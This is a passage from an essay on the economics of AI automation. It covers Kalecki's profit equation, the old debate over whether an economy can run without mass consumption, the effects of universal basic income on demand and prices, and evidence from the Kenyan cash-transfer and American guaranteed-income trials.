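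An agreement to limit layoffs would need every firm to join, and each would profit from secretly breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would work. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. With very many firms, the tax is $35, which cuts a firm's saving per task from $70 to $35 and lowers automation to the 35% that firms would choose if they cooperated. The revenue could pay for retraining, and if that helped people find well-paid work, the government could lower the tax.

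An automation tax would be harder to collect because tax officials would need to know which tasks AI had taken over. A tax in one country might also move automation abroad. The rate would need to be higher if AI produced more than the workers it replaced, because firms would then automate to win customers from one another as well as to cut costs.

Under the formulas, the tax would be unnecessary if people recovered all of their lost pay, because η would be 1, ℓ would be zero, and the firms' own choice would also be the cooperative one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a full recovery is unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But transfers count towards η too. A government that could afford to replace the lost pay in full would not need to slow automation to protect firms' sales, although people might then have less reason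 to look for new work.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the price falls until buyers take everything firms produce, so people buy as many goods after the layoffs as before and pay less for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the losses in money, and they acknowledge that this understates what people gain when prices fall. The cooperative rate stays the same even if AI produces ten times as much per task as a worker, because total spending doesn't change and the price falls in proportion. That rate protects firms' profits in dollars, but it is a poor guide to how much automation would be good for society because it doesn't reflect the extra output.

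Cheaper goods make Barro's nurses better off, but lower prices do little for a laid-off engineer whose mortgage payment is fixed in dollars. This is the most plausible part of the Citrini story. Real wages and prices also adjust slowly, so weak demand can cause unemployment before it makes goods cheap.

The model has no investment either. The $30 that a firm pays for AI, and the cost of fitting it into the business, drop out of the sector's sales, although in a real economy that money becomes income for chip makers, electricians and their suppliers. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include investment, owners who spend and a central bank, and they still find that firms ignore the damage their automation does to other firms' sales. In their numerical example, AI raises the capital share from 40% to 43%. What happens next depends on the central bank:

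- If it holds the interest rate after inflation constant, workers spend less, firms expect weak sales and do not raise investment, and output eventually falls by about 7%.
- If it adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%. Workers consume less at first but more in the long run.

Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. Their result gives some support to Noahpinion's claim, in the subtitle of *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". But they are less confident that a central bank could manage alone. Keeping everyone employed might cause inflation at first and later require interest rates below zero. They also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Their example moves only 3% of national income from workers to owners, far less than full automation would.

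### How much owners spend

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend nothing in the sector, then drop this assumption in an extension. Owners' spending barely changes how much firms automate. With ten firms and owners who spend 40% of their profits in the sector, automation falls from 66.5% to 64.5%, and with very many firms it does not fall at all. Owners' spending has a much larger effect on total sales. Each automated task removes $35 of workers' spending but gives owners another $70 before the fitting cost. If owners spent half of that in the sector, it would lose no sales.

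The damage to sales therefore depends on what owners do with their extra income. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, estimates how American consumer spending has moved with income and wealth.

| An extra dollar of | Extra consumer spending |
|---|---|
| After-tax income, excluding government transfers | 65 cents |
| Wealth held by the top fifth of households by income | 0.8 cents |
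| Wealth held by everyone else | 7.5 cents |
| Housing wealth, all households | about 5 cents |
| Shares, all households | just over 1 cent |

The first row includes dividends and business income as well as wages, but the contrast with shares is still large, and it seems to have affected actual spending. From 2012 to 2019, Americans spent about 4.5% less than their incomes and wealth would once have predicted. Beach and colleagues attribute nearly 90% of that shortfall to the growing concentration of wealth among high-income households. This is good evidence that the distribution of gains affects demand, but the economy still recovered, though slowly, and nothing like the Citrini spiral followed.

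High earners consume nearly in proportion to their pay. According to the Dallas Fed, the top fifth of American earners have received about 60% of earnings and accounted for 57% of consumption since 2020. If AI turned well-paid professionals' salaries into gains for shareholders, firms would lose some of their best customers.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, applied the Federal Reserve estimates to AI. The wealthiest 10% of Americans hold 87.4% of shares and mutual funds. If they spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else spends 7.5 cents, the average is

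0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 ≈ 1.6 cents

Each dollar that expected AI profits add to the value of shares (capitalised AI rent) leads to about 1.6 cents of consumption. The figure is approximate, partly because Bayraktar applied a spending rate for the top fifth by income to the top tenth by wealth. Bayraktar then weighed this spending against the wages that exposed workers lose and found that the American economy was close to balance. But Bayraktar assumed the wage effects, and small changes to them reverse the result.

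Owners' spending matters more than the gap between 1.6 cents and 65 cents suggests. The 65 cents is spending from an extra dollar of income, while the 1.6 cents is yearly spending from an extra dollar of share value, which represents many years of expected profits. At the 5% return used for the small economy, a dollar of share value brings in about 5 cents a year, and 1.6 cents is about a third of that. On this rough conversion, owners spend about a third of their extra yearly income, and households in general spend about two-thirds.

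These rates give a rough estimate for the whole economy. Suppose again that AI does a task for $30 that used to pay a worker $100, and the worker is left with 30% of the old pay. The worker has $70 less and cuts spending by about $45. Owners gain up to $70 and spend about $23 more. Consumption falls by about $22, before counting spending by whoever receives the $30 for the AI. Owners replace about half of the lost spending, far more than in the Citrini story. To keep sales where they were at unchanged prices, investment, government or foreign buyers would have to make up the rest.

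## Whether an economy can run without mass consumption

Under full automation nobody would have wages to spend, so owners, governments and foreigners would have to buy everything. Whether they could is partly a question of accounting.

In 1908, Jerome Levy, a small American wholesaler of knitted goods, was spending $1,000 on rent, merchandise and wages and expected to get $1,100 back. He knew that he put the $1,000 into circulation himself, but not where the other $100 came from (S Jay Levy, 2000, *Profits*). He set out to find the answer, and about 30 years later the Polish economist Michal Kalecki derived essentially the same one.

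### Where profits come from

Kalecki starts with an economy that has no government or foreign trade, in which workers spend everything they earn. Whatever firms sell becomes somebody's income, so

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

Workers' consumption equals wages, so the two cancel:

profits = owners' consumption + investment

Firms as a group get back what they pay in wages, but no more than that. The extra $100 has to come from what owners spend on themselves and on new equipment. With a government, foreign trade and workers who save, the equation becomes

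profits after tax = owners' consumption + investment + government deficit + trade surplus − workers' saving

A government deficit adds to profits because the government pays the private sector more than it collects in taxes. Workers' saving reduces profits because the wages they save don't return to firms as sales.

The small economy fits this equation. Its owners spend $140 on consumption and firms invest $200, for a total of $340. Subtracting the $20 that workers save from their pay leaves $320, which is what the owners keep after tax.

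The equation is an identity that holds every year, so it cannot by itself show whether high spending causes high profits or the reverse. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, argues that spending comes first, because owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much their firms will sell.

### An economy with no wages

Now let machines replace all sixty workers in the small economy. Firms could still produce $1,000 of goods a year, but a hundred people have no income and the ten owners are the only buyers. Without wages or taxes, every dollar of sales is profit. If owners consume a fraction *q* of their profits and invest *I*, then

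profits = *I* ÷ (1 − *q*)

This is a simple case of a formula in heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki*. The owners used to consume $140 of their $320, so *q* is about 0.44. The table compares keeping *q* at that level with three ways of selling everything the machines can make.

| | Owners' consumption | Investment | Spending by the other hundred | Total sales | Profits after tax |
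|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep their old habits | $156 | $200 | $0 | $356 | $356 |
| Owners invest more | $438 | $562 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owners consume more | $800 | $200 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A 64% profits tax pays for a UBI | $156 | $200 | $644 | $1,000 | $356 |

If owners keep their old habits, the economy collapses as Reich and Ford fear. Firms sell about a third of what they could produce, and owners earn hardly more than they did before firms adopted robots.

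But the collapse isn't inevitable. If the owners invest or consume enough, firms sell everything and the owners receive all the income, while a hundred people starve or live on charity. Profits require buyers, but the identity doesn't require many of them, so an economy can be viable for its owners while most people have no income.

The last row of the table supports Ford's case for UBI. The government taxes only the owners to pay each of the hundred $6.44, yet the owners keep as much after tax as they did in the slump. To keep the sums simple, the payment goes only to people without income. Each dollar of tax comes back to firms as a sale, and all of it is profit because no wages have to come out of it. This works only while machines stand idle. Once firms are producing all they can, a higher tax takes goods away from the owners. Each owner would also rather avoid the tax and sell to people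 whose UBI the other nine had paid for.

UBI is thus one way out of the slump, but it is the worst of the three for the owners. They would keep $1,000 instead of $356 if they found enough to buy or build for themselves.

### The dispute over machines that make machines

Economists argued about this possibility long before anybody expected full automation. Underconsumption theorists held that production must ultimately serve mass consumers, and that workers' poverty would leave a growing output unsold. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who first published his views in 1894, disagreed. He argued that if firms expanded the branches of industry in the right proportions, they would provide one another with a market. Mines would supply steelworks, steelworks would supply machine builders, and machine builders would equip more mines. He concluded that total demand could grow while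 total consumption fell, though he admitted that this sounded absurd. In his view, crises happened only because firms got the proportions wrong.

In the economy without wages, this would mean that owners cut their consumption from $438 to $300 and raised investment from $562 to $800. Sales would grow from $1,000 to $1,100 if firms had the capacity to produce more, even though people consumed less.

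Rosa Luxemburg quoted Tugan-Baranovsky at length in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) in order to refute him. Her main objection was that he had proved his case only on paper, where growth can continue indefinitely. He had put different figures into Karl Marx's numerical tables of a growing economy and treated the consistency of the results as evidence about real economies.

Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of real evidence was that industries making machines and materials were growing faster than industries making consumer goods. Luxemburg accepted this but explained it differently. As labour becomes more productive, a society spends more of its working time on equipment and less on the final product, and she expected this shift to happen even faster in a socialist economy run entirely for human needs. She cites the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who gave the example of a shirt. A peasant household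 once grew the flax and made the linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms supplied the cotton, rails, steam engines and wagons, but the final product people wanted was still the shirt.

The Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin gave a neater reply in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), pointing out that the level of consumption is itself one of the proportions an economy has to get right. Firms that build far more machines than consumer demand requires have therefore made the kind of mistake that Tugan-Baranovsky blamed for crises.

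These are good arguments about the economies of their time, where firms bought machines ultimately to sell consumer goods such as shirts. They do not show that an economy of machine builders is impossible, and Mainwaring, in *Tugan's "Bubble"*, also thinks the Marxist replies fell short. If a few owners wanted ever more machines for their own sake, or for a huge project such as settling other planets, total spending could still match total output.

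Kalecki asked instead whether owners would want to invest that much, year after year. If they became cautious and cut investment from $562 to $450, sales would fall to $800 by the formula above, and a fifth of the machines would stand idle. Owners with idle machines have little reason to order new ones, so they may cut investment again. Kalecki saw no reason why the economy must then recover its old growth. It might settle at a level where firms only replaced what wore out. He admitted that neither Marx nor modern economists had a satisfactory theory of what makes owners invest, so he did not claim to know where the decline would stop.

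Luxemburg believed that capitalism could keep growing only by selling to buyers outside the system, such as peasants, colonies and governments. Kalecki thought she overstated the case. She had imagined capitalists deciding as a class whether to invest, and giving up because they could see no final market, but each firm decides for itself. He still agreed that growth cannot be taken for granted. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, argues that even Luxemburg was worried about too little investment, rather than too little consumption as most readers assume.

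Kalecki thought the most important outside buyer after 1945 was the government, especially when it bought weapons. Its purchases added to total sales if it paid for them by borrowing or by taxing capitalists, but much of the effect disappeared if it taxed workers, who then bought less. By the same reasoning, a UBI funded by taxing wages mostly moves spending from one group of consumers to another, while one funded by taxing owners' savings creates new sales.

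In an essay on automation with Adam Szeworski, reprinted in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991), Kalecki distinguished the jobs that firms create by building automatic equipment from the jobs that the equipment then destroys. If firms install the same amount each year, the number of people building it stays constant, while the number of people the equipment has replaced keeps growing. Employment therefore rises at first and falls later, so an investment boom can hide the loss of customers for years.

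The essay uses a simple calculation to show how income moves to owners. A product needs $70 of materials and $30 of labour, and the firm adds 35% for overheads and profit. That margin is $35, or about 1.2 times wages. If automation halves the labour cost to $15 and the firm still adds 35%, the margin is about $30, or twice the wages. The product gets cheaper, but once materials are paid for, workers' share of the remaining revenue falls from 46% to about a third. Kalecki and Szeworski expected this to reduce demand for consumer goods and raise unemployment further.

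### When owners can finance automation alone

Workers also supply some of the savings that pay for new machines. If automation cut their incomes before owners could replace those savings, further automation might lack funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which this danger ends, because saving from capital and artificial labour alone can finance more automation. Artificial labour means AI and robots that do human work but that people can own and accumulate like other capital.

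Let *Y*ₖ be the income from ordinary capital and *Y*ₐ the income from artificial labour, and let *s*ₖ and *s*ₐ be the fractions that owners save. If *T* is the cost of maintaining the whole system and automating the next set of tasks, breakaway requires

*s*ₖ*Y*ₖ + *s*ₐ*Y*ₐ ≥ *T*

For example, suppose that owners save half their income, workers save 5%, and *T* is $310.

| | Output | Income from capital | Income from artificial labour | Wages | Owners' saving | Workers' saving |
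|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000 | $400 | $200 | $400 | $300 | $20 |
| After more automation | $980 | $392 | $258 | $330 | $325 | $16.50 |

At first the owners are $10 short and need some of the workers' savings. After more automation, they can pay for everything themselves even though output has fallen, because income has moved from people who save little to people who save a lot. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model. To stay past breakaway, an economy must also keep generating enough extra saving to cover any rise in *T* as automation advances.

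Breakaway does not depend on how many tasks machines can do. It can happen while people still do much of the work, and an economy with very few human tasks left might still need workers' savings. Breakaway also doesn't determine what happens to workers. Adding artificial labour lowers total wages if it replaces people easily and raises them if it does not. When capital receives 40% of income, as in the example, total wages fall if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above 2.5 and rise if it is below.

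The result weakens the argument that automation must defeat itself because impoverished workers could no longer help pay for the machines. But it doesn't show that firms would have enough customers, because Edhan and Hellman assume that firms can sell whatever they produce. In the second row of the table, owners and workers together save $341.50, while continuing the automation costs only $310. Their savings comfortably cover that cost, but the remaining $31.50 is a shortfall in sales unless somebody invests it in something else or the government or foreigners buy the goods.

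Kalecki would also have doubted that saving limits investment. He and John Maynard Keynes assumed that investment determines saving, according to *Kalecki's profit equation after 80 years*. If owners order more machines while there is spare capacity, the orders create profits, and the profits provide the saving. On this view, if automation stalls, it is more likely because owners see no use for more machines than because they cannot afford them.

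### Why owners might disagree about keeping a middle class

The owners described so far act as a single group, but a firm that sells bread and a firm that sells holidays need different customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) builds a model around this difference.

People in the model buy one unit of each good in order of need, and stop when their money runs out. Anybody can make any good by an old, expensive method. For each good, a single "oligarch" also owns a cheaper modern method, which needs a team of skilled staff however much the firm sells. Mass production is therefore worthwhile only if enough people can afford the good, and the salaries of skilled staff help to create those customers. AI then replaces all the skilled staff. This saves each oligarch money, but the middle class disappears, and everybody is left with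 the wage for basic labour.

Suppose that the wage is $100, the old method costs $10 per unit and the modern method $2. The oligarch charges $10, because at any higher price the old producers would take the customers. With wage *w*, old cost *c*, modern cost *m* and a tax rate *t* on profits that pays for a UBI, the number of goods each person can buy is

*n* = *w* ÷ (*c*(1 − *t*) + *mt*)

| Tax on profits | UBI | Goods each person buys | Profit per sale after tax | Total profit per customer after tax |
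|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10 | $8 | $80 |
| 25% | $25 | 12.5 | $6 | $75 |
| 62.5% | $100 | 20 | $3 | $60 |
| 75% | $150 | 25 | $2 | $50 |

The maker of the fifth good, perhaps bread, wants no tax because everybody buys bread anyway and a tax would only reduce the profit. The maker of the twentieth good, perhaps a foreign holiday, sells nothing to the public without a UBI and wants a tax of exactly 62.5%. A lower tax would leave customers unable to afford the holiday, and a higher one would take more profit without bringing in new customers.

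If the holiday firm could set policy alone, it would choose AI with a UBI. If the government could not collect more than 25%, the firm would prefer to block AI, because skilled workers' salaries would then be the only way to keep its customers.

Saint-Paul also considers a government that sells its decisions to the highest bidder. A 62.5% tax costs the makers of the first ten goods, the necessities, $5 per sale, or $50 per customer. It earns the makers of the next ten, the luxuries, $3 per sale, or $30 per customer. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid the makers of luxuries and get AI without redistribution. If they expect popular pressure to force high taxes on them once AI arrives, they pay to have AI blocked instead.

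In slides on the same model, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy* (2024), Saint-Paul explains that oligarchs as a group oppose the payment because a dollar given to the public never brings them more than a dollar of extra profit. But a UBI might cost them little. In the example, a payment of $100 lowers total profit by only $20, from $80 to $60, because the other $80 comes back through sales. The $20 is the cost of making ten more goods for each person, using labour that would otherwise have served the owners.

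The results depend on who holds power. Saint-Paul gives all of it to the oligarchs to see whether self-interest alone would lead them to support redistribution. The results also change if oligarchs value staying in business for its own sake, in which case the makers of luxuries may pay enough to keep AI out.

A more serious limitation is that people in the model always have some work. If *w* is zero, the formula gives zero goods and no UBI at any tax rate below 100%, because the government taxes only profits from sales to the public. In a fully automated economy, the government could also tax what firms earn by selling machines and luxuries to owners. Bread makers, who oppose redistribution when their customers can pay without it, would then have good reason to support UBI, because people with no other income would spend their first dollars on food.

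### How concentrated consumption already is

Saint-Paul treats the owners' purchases as too thinly spread to support mass production. But rich American households are already a large market, especially if Moody's is right that the top tenth of earners account for nearly half of consumer spending.

The Moody's estimate is hard to reconcile with the Dallas Fed's 57% for the whole top fifth. If both were right, the second-richest tenth of households would do less than a tenth of the spending, which means they would spend less than the average household despite earning more than four-fifths of the population. The two estimates cover different periods and may define income and consumption differently, but the Moody's figure looks too high. If the second tenth spends 50% more than the average household, the Dallas Fed figure leaves 42% for the top tenth.

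Firms have adapted without any crisis to an economy in which the top tenth of households do 42% of the spending. But the other 90% still do more than half. To replace them completely, the top tenth would have to spend about 2.4 times as much as now, and those among them who live on salaries could not. The owners of automated capital might be a much smaller group than the top tenth.

They would also buy different things. Ten owners cannot eat as much as 110 people, so supermarkets and makers of cheap clothes would shrink while builders of data centres, laboratories and private estates expanded. A rapid shift could bankrupt many firms and cause a long slump. Afterwards, though, the surviving firms would no longer depend on spending by the public, so their owners would lose their commercial reason to support a UBI.

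## How a basic income moves money and affects work

Suppose a government in an economy without wages collects $100 from the owners of firms and pays it out as a UBI. The public spends the money on food, rent and entertainment, so firms as a group take in $100, all of it profit. At a tax rate of 90%, the government gets $90 back and the owners keep $10.

Exley argues that this $10 makes UBI impossible under private ownership. The government now has only $90 to pay out, so firms sell $90 of goods and the tax brings in $81. The following rounds bring in $73, $66 and $59. The government could print the missing money, but Exley expects that to cause accelerating inflation. On this argument, only a 100% tax rate stops the decline, and that is effectively public ownership.

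### Testing the leak

The owners in this story put their $10 away and never buy anything with it. To see how much depends on that, let *t* be the tax rate and *c* the fraction of after-tax profit that owners spend on newly made goods, either for themselves or for their firms. If firms take in *R* in one round, the public spends *tR* and the owners spend *c*(1 − *t*)*R*. In the next round, firms take in

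*R* × (*t* + *c*(1 − *t*))

If *t* is 0.9 and *c* is 0, sales shrink by a tenth each round, as Exley calculates. If *c* is 1, the expression equals *R* at every tax rate, so sales don't shrink. The table shows what is left of $100 in sales after ten rounds.

| Share of after-tax profit that owners spend | 35% tax | 90% tax |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $35 |
| Half | $2 | $60 |
| Nine-tenths | $51 | $90 |
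| All | $100 | $100 |

Exley is right that a higher tax helps when owners hoard, because it takes money they would not have spent. But profit takes money out of circulation only when owners hoard it. An owner who spends the whole $10 on a holiday or a new machine returns it to firms, just as a UBI recipient does.

Sales reach zero only if owners also cut their spending in step with their income. Real owners still buy food and replace broken machines in a bad year. If they spend a fixed amount *F* each round, sales settle at *F* ÷ (1 − *t*). With a 90% tax, sales settle at $100 if owners spend $10 each round and at $50 if they spend $5. Hoarding can therefore cause a deep slump, like the one in the economy without wages, but sales stay above zero.

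Exley argues that today's economy has not collapsed, even though owners take profits out of it, because they reinvest those profits in projects that hire people. An AI-run start-up, in Exley's account, hires nobody, so the money "never comes back as wages".

Money can return to customers without becoming wages. Suppose a business owner spends $10 on a computer from a factory with no staff. The government takes $9 of that in tax and pays it to the public as a basic income, which they spend in shops. Taxes and UBI now move money from firms to customers, as wages used to, whether people or robots built the computer. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, likewise call it a fallacy that people must earn wages to keep the economy going.

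The remaining concern in Exley's argument is that owners may spend too little. By rough figures for American households, owners consume about a third of any extra income. They would have to invest the other two-thirds every year, and Kalecki saw no guarantee that they would.

### Printing money and rising prices

If owners hoard $10 every round, the government can create $10 each time to replace it. The public then still has $100 to spend on the same amount of goods that firms sold for $100 last round. The new money shouldn't raise prices, because total spending hasn't grown.

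The danger is that the owners could spend their idle money all at once. After twenty rounds they hold $200, and if they spent it in a single round, buyers would be spending $300 on goods worth $100 at the old prices. The government would have to stop creating money and quickly raise taxes on the owners. Growth reduces this danger. If a round takes a year, sales grow by 5% a year, and owners always hoard 10% of sales, their hoard levels off at about twice yearly sales.

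Whether a UBI raises prices depends mostly on whether sellers can supply more of what recipients want. Firms with idle machines can meet the extra demand at roughly the old price. If firms already produce all they can, a tax-funded UBI shifts spending from owners to the public. Owners order fewer yachts and the public orders more food, so food prices rise until firms move machines and materials from yachts to food.

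Firms can't do this with land. If a district has 100 flats and 150 households want to live there, the rent settles at a level that only 100 of them will pay. Suppose a UBI then makes every household $500 a month better off, and each is willing to put $200 of it towards a flat there. The rent rises by $200, the same 100 households live in the district, and their landlords receive 40% of the payment.

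Builders can offset some of the rise in housing costs if planning rules let them add flats. The rise is also smaller if some of the households competing for homes pay the tax that funds the UBI, since they then have less to spend on housing. People whose income doesn't depend on a nearby job can also move somewhere cheaper, which most workers can't easily do.

### An experiment on a whole local economy

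Most trials of cash payments are too small to affect prices. An exception took place in rural western Kenya between 2014 and 2017, when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The money came in three instalments over eight months and equalled about 75% of what a recipient household spent in a year. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, followed the effects across 653 villages. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity.)

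At the peak of the programme, the payments were worth about 16% of a year's output in the villages that received them. Egger and colleagues randomly chose those villages, as well as which areas would have two-thirds of their villages in the programme and which would have one-third. This let them measure what happened to people who received no payments but lived near many recipients.

| | Estimated effect |
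|---|---|
| Spending by recipient households | +13% |
| Spending by other households | +13% |
| Firms' revenue in villages that received money | +65% |
| Firms' revenue in villages that did not | +48% |
| Average consumer prices | +0.1% |

The spending figures date from about a year and a half after the payments began, when recipients had probably spent much of the money. Households that received nothing had extra income, mostly from higher wages as local firms sold more. They had not borrowed more or lived on gifts from their neighbours. Recipients did not work fewer hours.

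Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar added about $2.50 to local output over 29 months. The standard error is 1.4, so the true figure could easily be close to 1 or close to 4. A simple calculation shows how a dollar can add more than a dollar. Households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services that local people produced. Those people then spent 76% of their 76 cents, and so on:

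0.76 + 0.58 + 0.44 + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

This is the same shrinking series as Exley's, except that 24% of the money leaks out each round instead of 10%. A single payment eventually fades away, but it creates several rounds of sales first. By the same arithmetic, the first $100 in Exley's example leads to $1,000 of sales in total.

Prices barely moved, even in the months with the largest payments. Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that many businesses had time to spare, so they could produce more for extra customers without much extra labour or equipment. The average non-farm business saw only 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner would sit idle until someone brought grain.

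Prices rose slightly more in remote markets, where supplies are harder to bring in. Egger and colleagues also cite a study of transfers in the Philippines, which found that prices of protein-rich foods rose by 5–7%. Their evidence on land is weaker. Villagers' own estimates of land prices rose by 9–14%, as one would expect with a fixed supply, but the estimates vary so much that chance could explain the rise, and farmland rents showed no clear change.

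Like these villages, a fully automated economy in a slump would have spare capacity, because it would have too few customers to keep its machines fully used. A UBI could then raise output with little inflation. Once the machines were running at full capacity, the Kenyan result would no longer be a good guide.

### Replacing salaries or paying everyone the same

AI may take many office jobs long before full automation, while builders and nurses are still in demand. Exley estimates that replacing the lost salaries at that stage would cost $6 trillion a year, and thinks further layoffs could push the cost past $10 trillion. American corporate profits before tax are about $4.3 trillion, so Exley concludes that even seizing all of them would not be enough.

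This compares the cost after automation with profits before automation. If firms stop paying $6 trillion in salaries and sell the same output at the same prices, their profits rise by $6 trillion, minus whatever they pay for AI. Exley expects competition to eliminate that gain, which is a separate and more serious argument.

Exley describes a different problem with salary replacement. An accountant collects $130,000 for staying at home, while a neighbour gets up at 5 a.m. to haul building materials for $50,000. It is hard to imagine the neighbour accepting this, or agreeing that the accountant's children should inherit the arrangement. A flat UBI avoids this problem. The table assumes a payment of $20,000, which is roughly what each person would receive if $6 trillion were divided equally.

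| | Accountant without a job | Builder with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Old salaries | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| Government replaces lost salaries | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| UBI of $20,000, no tax on wages | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| UBI of $20,000, 25% tax on wages | $20,000 | $57,500 |

Under the UBI, the builder is always better off working, but the accountant has lost $110,000 a year and perhaps a house. A government therefore has to choose how much of that loss to replace, and the closer it brings the accountant to the old salary, the more of the builder's grievance returns.

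Salary replacement also discourages people from finding new work. If the payment stops when the accountant takes a job, retraining as a builder means giving up $130,000 to earn $50,000. A UBI continues when the accountant starts work as a builder, so the after-tax wage is all extra income.

A UBI can reduce work in two ways. People with more money can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. If the government funds the payment by taxing wages, an extra hour of work pays less, so people have less reason to work it. This is the substitution effect. A UBI funded from profits or land has only the income effect.

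### Korinek and Juelfs's case for phasing work out

Korinek and Juelfs don't regard the income effect as a loss. They argue that if someone quits after receiving a UBI, the job was not worth doing at that wage, and the person did it only because of money troubles. They think society should phase out work as machines produce more, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their work least.

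Their argument starts with one person, who could produce *w* by working all the available time and has an income *T* from capital or transfers. The person needs *c*₀ to survive. If *T* + *w* is less than *c*₀, the person dies, and Korinek and Juelfs warn that this would be the fate of most people in a free market once machines could do everything for less than it costs to keep a human alive. If *T* alone is more than *c*₀, the person does best not to work when *w* is at or below

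*v*′(1) ÷ *u*′(*T* − *c*₀)

Here *v*′(1) is the value of the first bit of free time that work takes away, and *u*′ is the value of another dollar to spend. An extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money, so the threshold rises with *T*.

Suppose, for example, that survival costs $10,000 and that a person's welfare is ln(spending − $10,000) + ln(share of time free). The threshold is then *T* − $10,000. The table shows how much of their available time two people would choose to work.

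| Income without working | Could earn at most $40,000 | Could earn at most $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 38% | 48% |
| $50,000 | 0% | 40% |
| $210,000 | 0% | 0% |

The less productive person stops working first. Korinek and Juelfs recommend the same order for society as a whole, because less productive workers value free time as much as anyone else does, and society loses less output when they stop. People who love their jobs could keep working even if what they produced was worthless.

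Free time also reduces the compensation people need. With the same formula and $10,000 of other income, somebody who earns $130,000 would be just as well off with $65,000 and no job. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85% of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work, and infer that most people could accept less than their wage to stop working. If so, it would take less than Exley's $6 trillion to leave the accountants no worse off.

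The formula leaves out the colleagues, status and sense of purpose that jobs provide. Korinek and Juelfs cite research linking job loss to worse health, social withdrawal and poorer school results for the children of those affected. Retirement, however, makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the effects of not working depend largely on the social setting, and that a society without work would need new customs and institutions to replace what jobs provide. They admit that this might take a generation.

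Their ideal arrangement would not satisfy the builder. It gives everyone the same amount to spend, so people whose work is still needed get no extra reward for doing it and end up worse off than those who have stopped working. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge this and present the arrangement as a benchmark that ignores incentives. Their practical proposals let individuals choose whether to work, as a UBI does.

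A UBI could also help the builder indirectly. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, when everybody has more income from sources other than work, people offer less work, and employers must raise wages to attract them. Workers can also hold out for better conditions, which matters to somebody whose knees are wearing out. Employers and their customers would bear the cost. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that this partly explains why owners of capital like cuts to social benefits.

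For now, they prefer benefits aimed at people with low incomes, without a work requirement, because these cost less than a UBI and help the poor more. They would also introduce a small UBI now and tie it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labour. In the small economy, a UBI funded by 5% of profits would pay $20 a year at first and $35 after machines replaced half the workers, and the increase wouldn't require a new law.

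The alternative is to guarantee everybody a job. Exley says this would fail for the same reason as UBI, because owners would keep some of the money in each round. That objection is no stronger here than it was against UBI. Exley also asks what useful work the government would find for people when AI does most tasks better, which is much harder to answer. Korinek and Juelfs would make benefits conditional on work only where the work did some good that people ignore when deciding for themselves whether to work, such as holding a community together. They doubt that voters could agree on what counts.

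### What people did with $1,000 a month

The best American evidence on work comes from a trial that Altman helped to fund, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900. They randomly chose 1,000 participants to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, partly to keep them answering surveys. Across both groups, 96% of participants completed the final main survey.

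Recipients worked less than the comparison group. Their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, they worked one to two hours less a week, and they earned about $1,800 less a year, not counting the payments. Their partners cut hours by about as much. Household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for each dollar of payment.

These differences are between two groups whose earnings were both rising. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, average individual income, excluding the payments, rose from about $21,000 in both groups at the start to $36,278 for recipients and $38,167 for the comparison group in the third year. Including the payments, recipients averaged $48,278 and the comparison group $38,767.

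Vivalt and colleagues also tested several benefits that supporters expect from a guaranteed income. Recipients did not find better jobs, although they could afford to search for longer, and the data rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. They were more interested in starting businesses but not clearly more likely to start one. They spent most of the time they gained by working less on leisure, and reported greater wellbeing only in the first year. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the evidence is weak.

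Whether this is bad depends on how much society needs the work. An economy short of nurses and builders is worse off when they cut their hours, and a government that relies on wage taxes loses revenue, though here the loss was only about 4 cents per dollar paid out. If AI had left too few jobs, the same response would open some up to people who wanted them.

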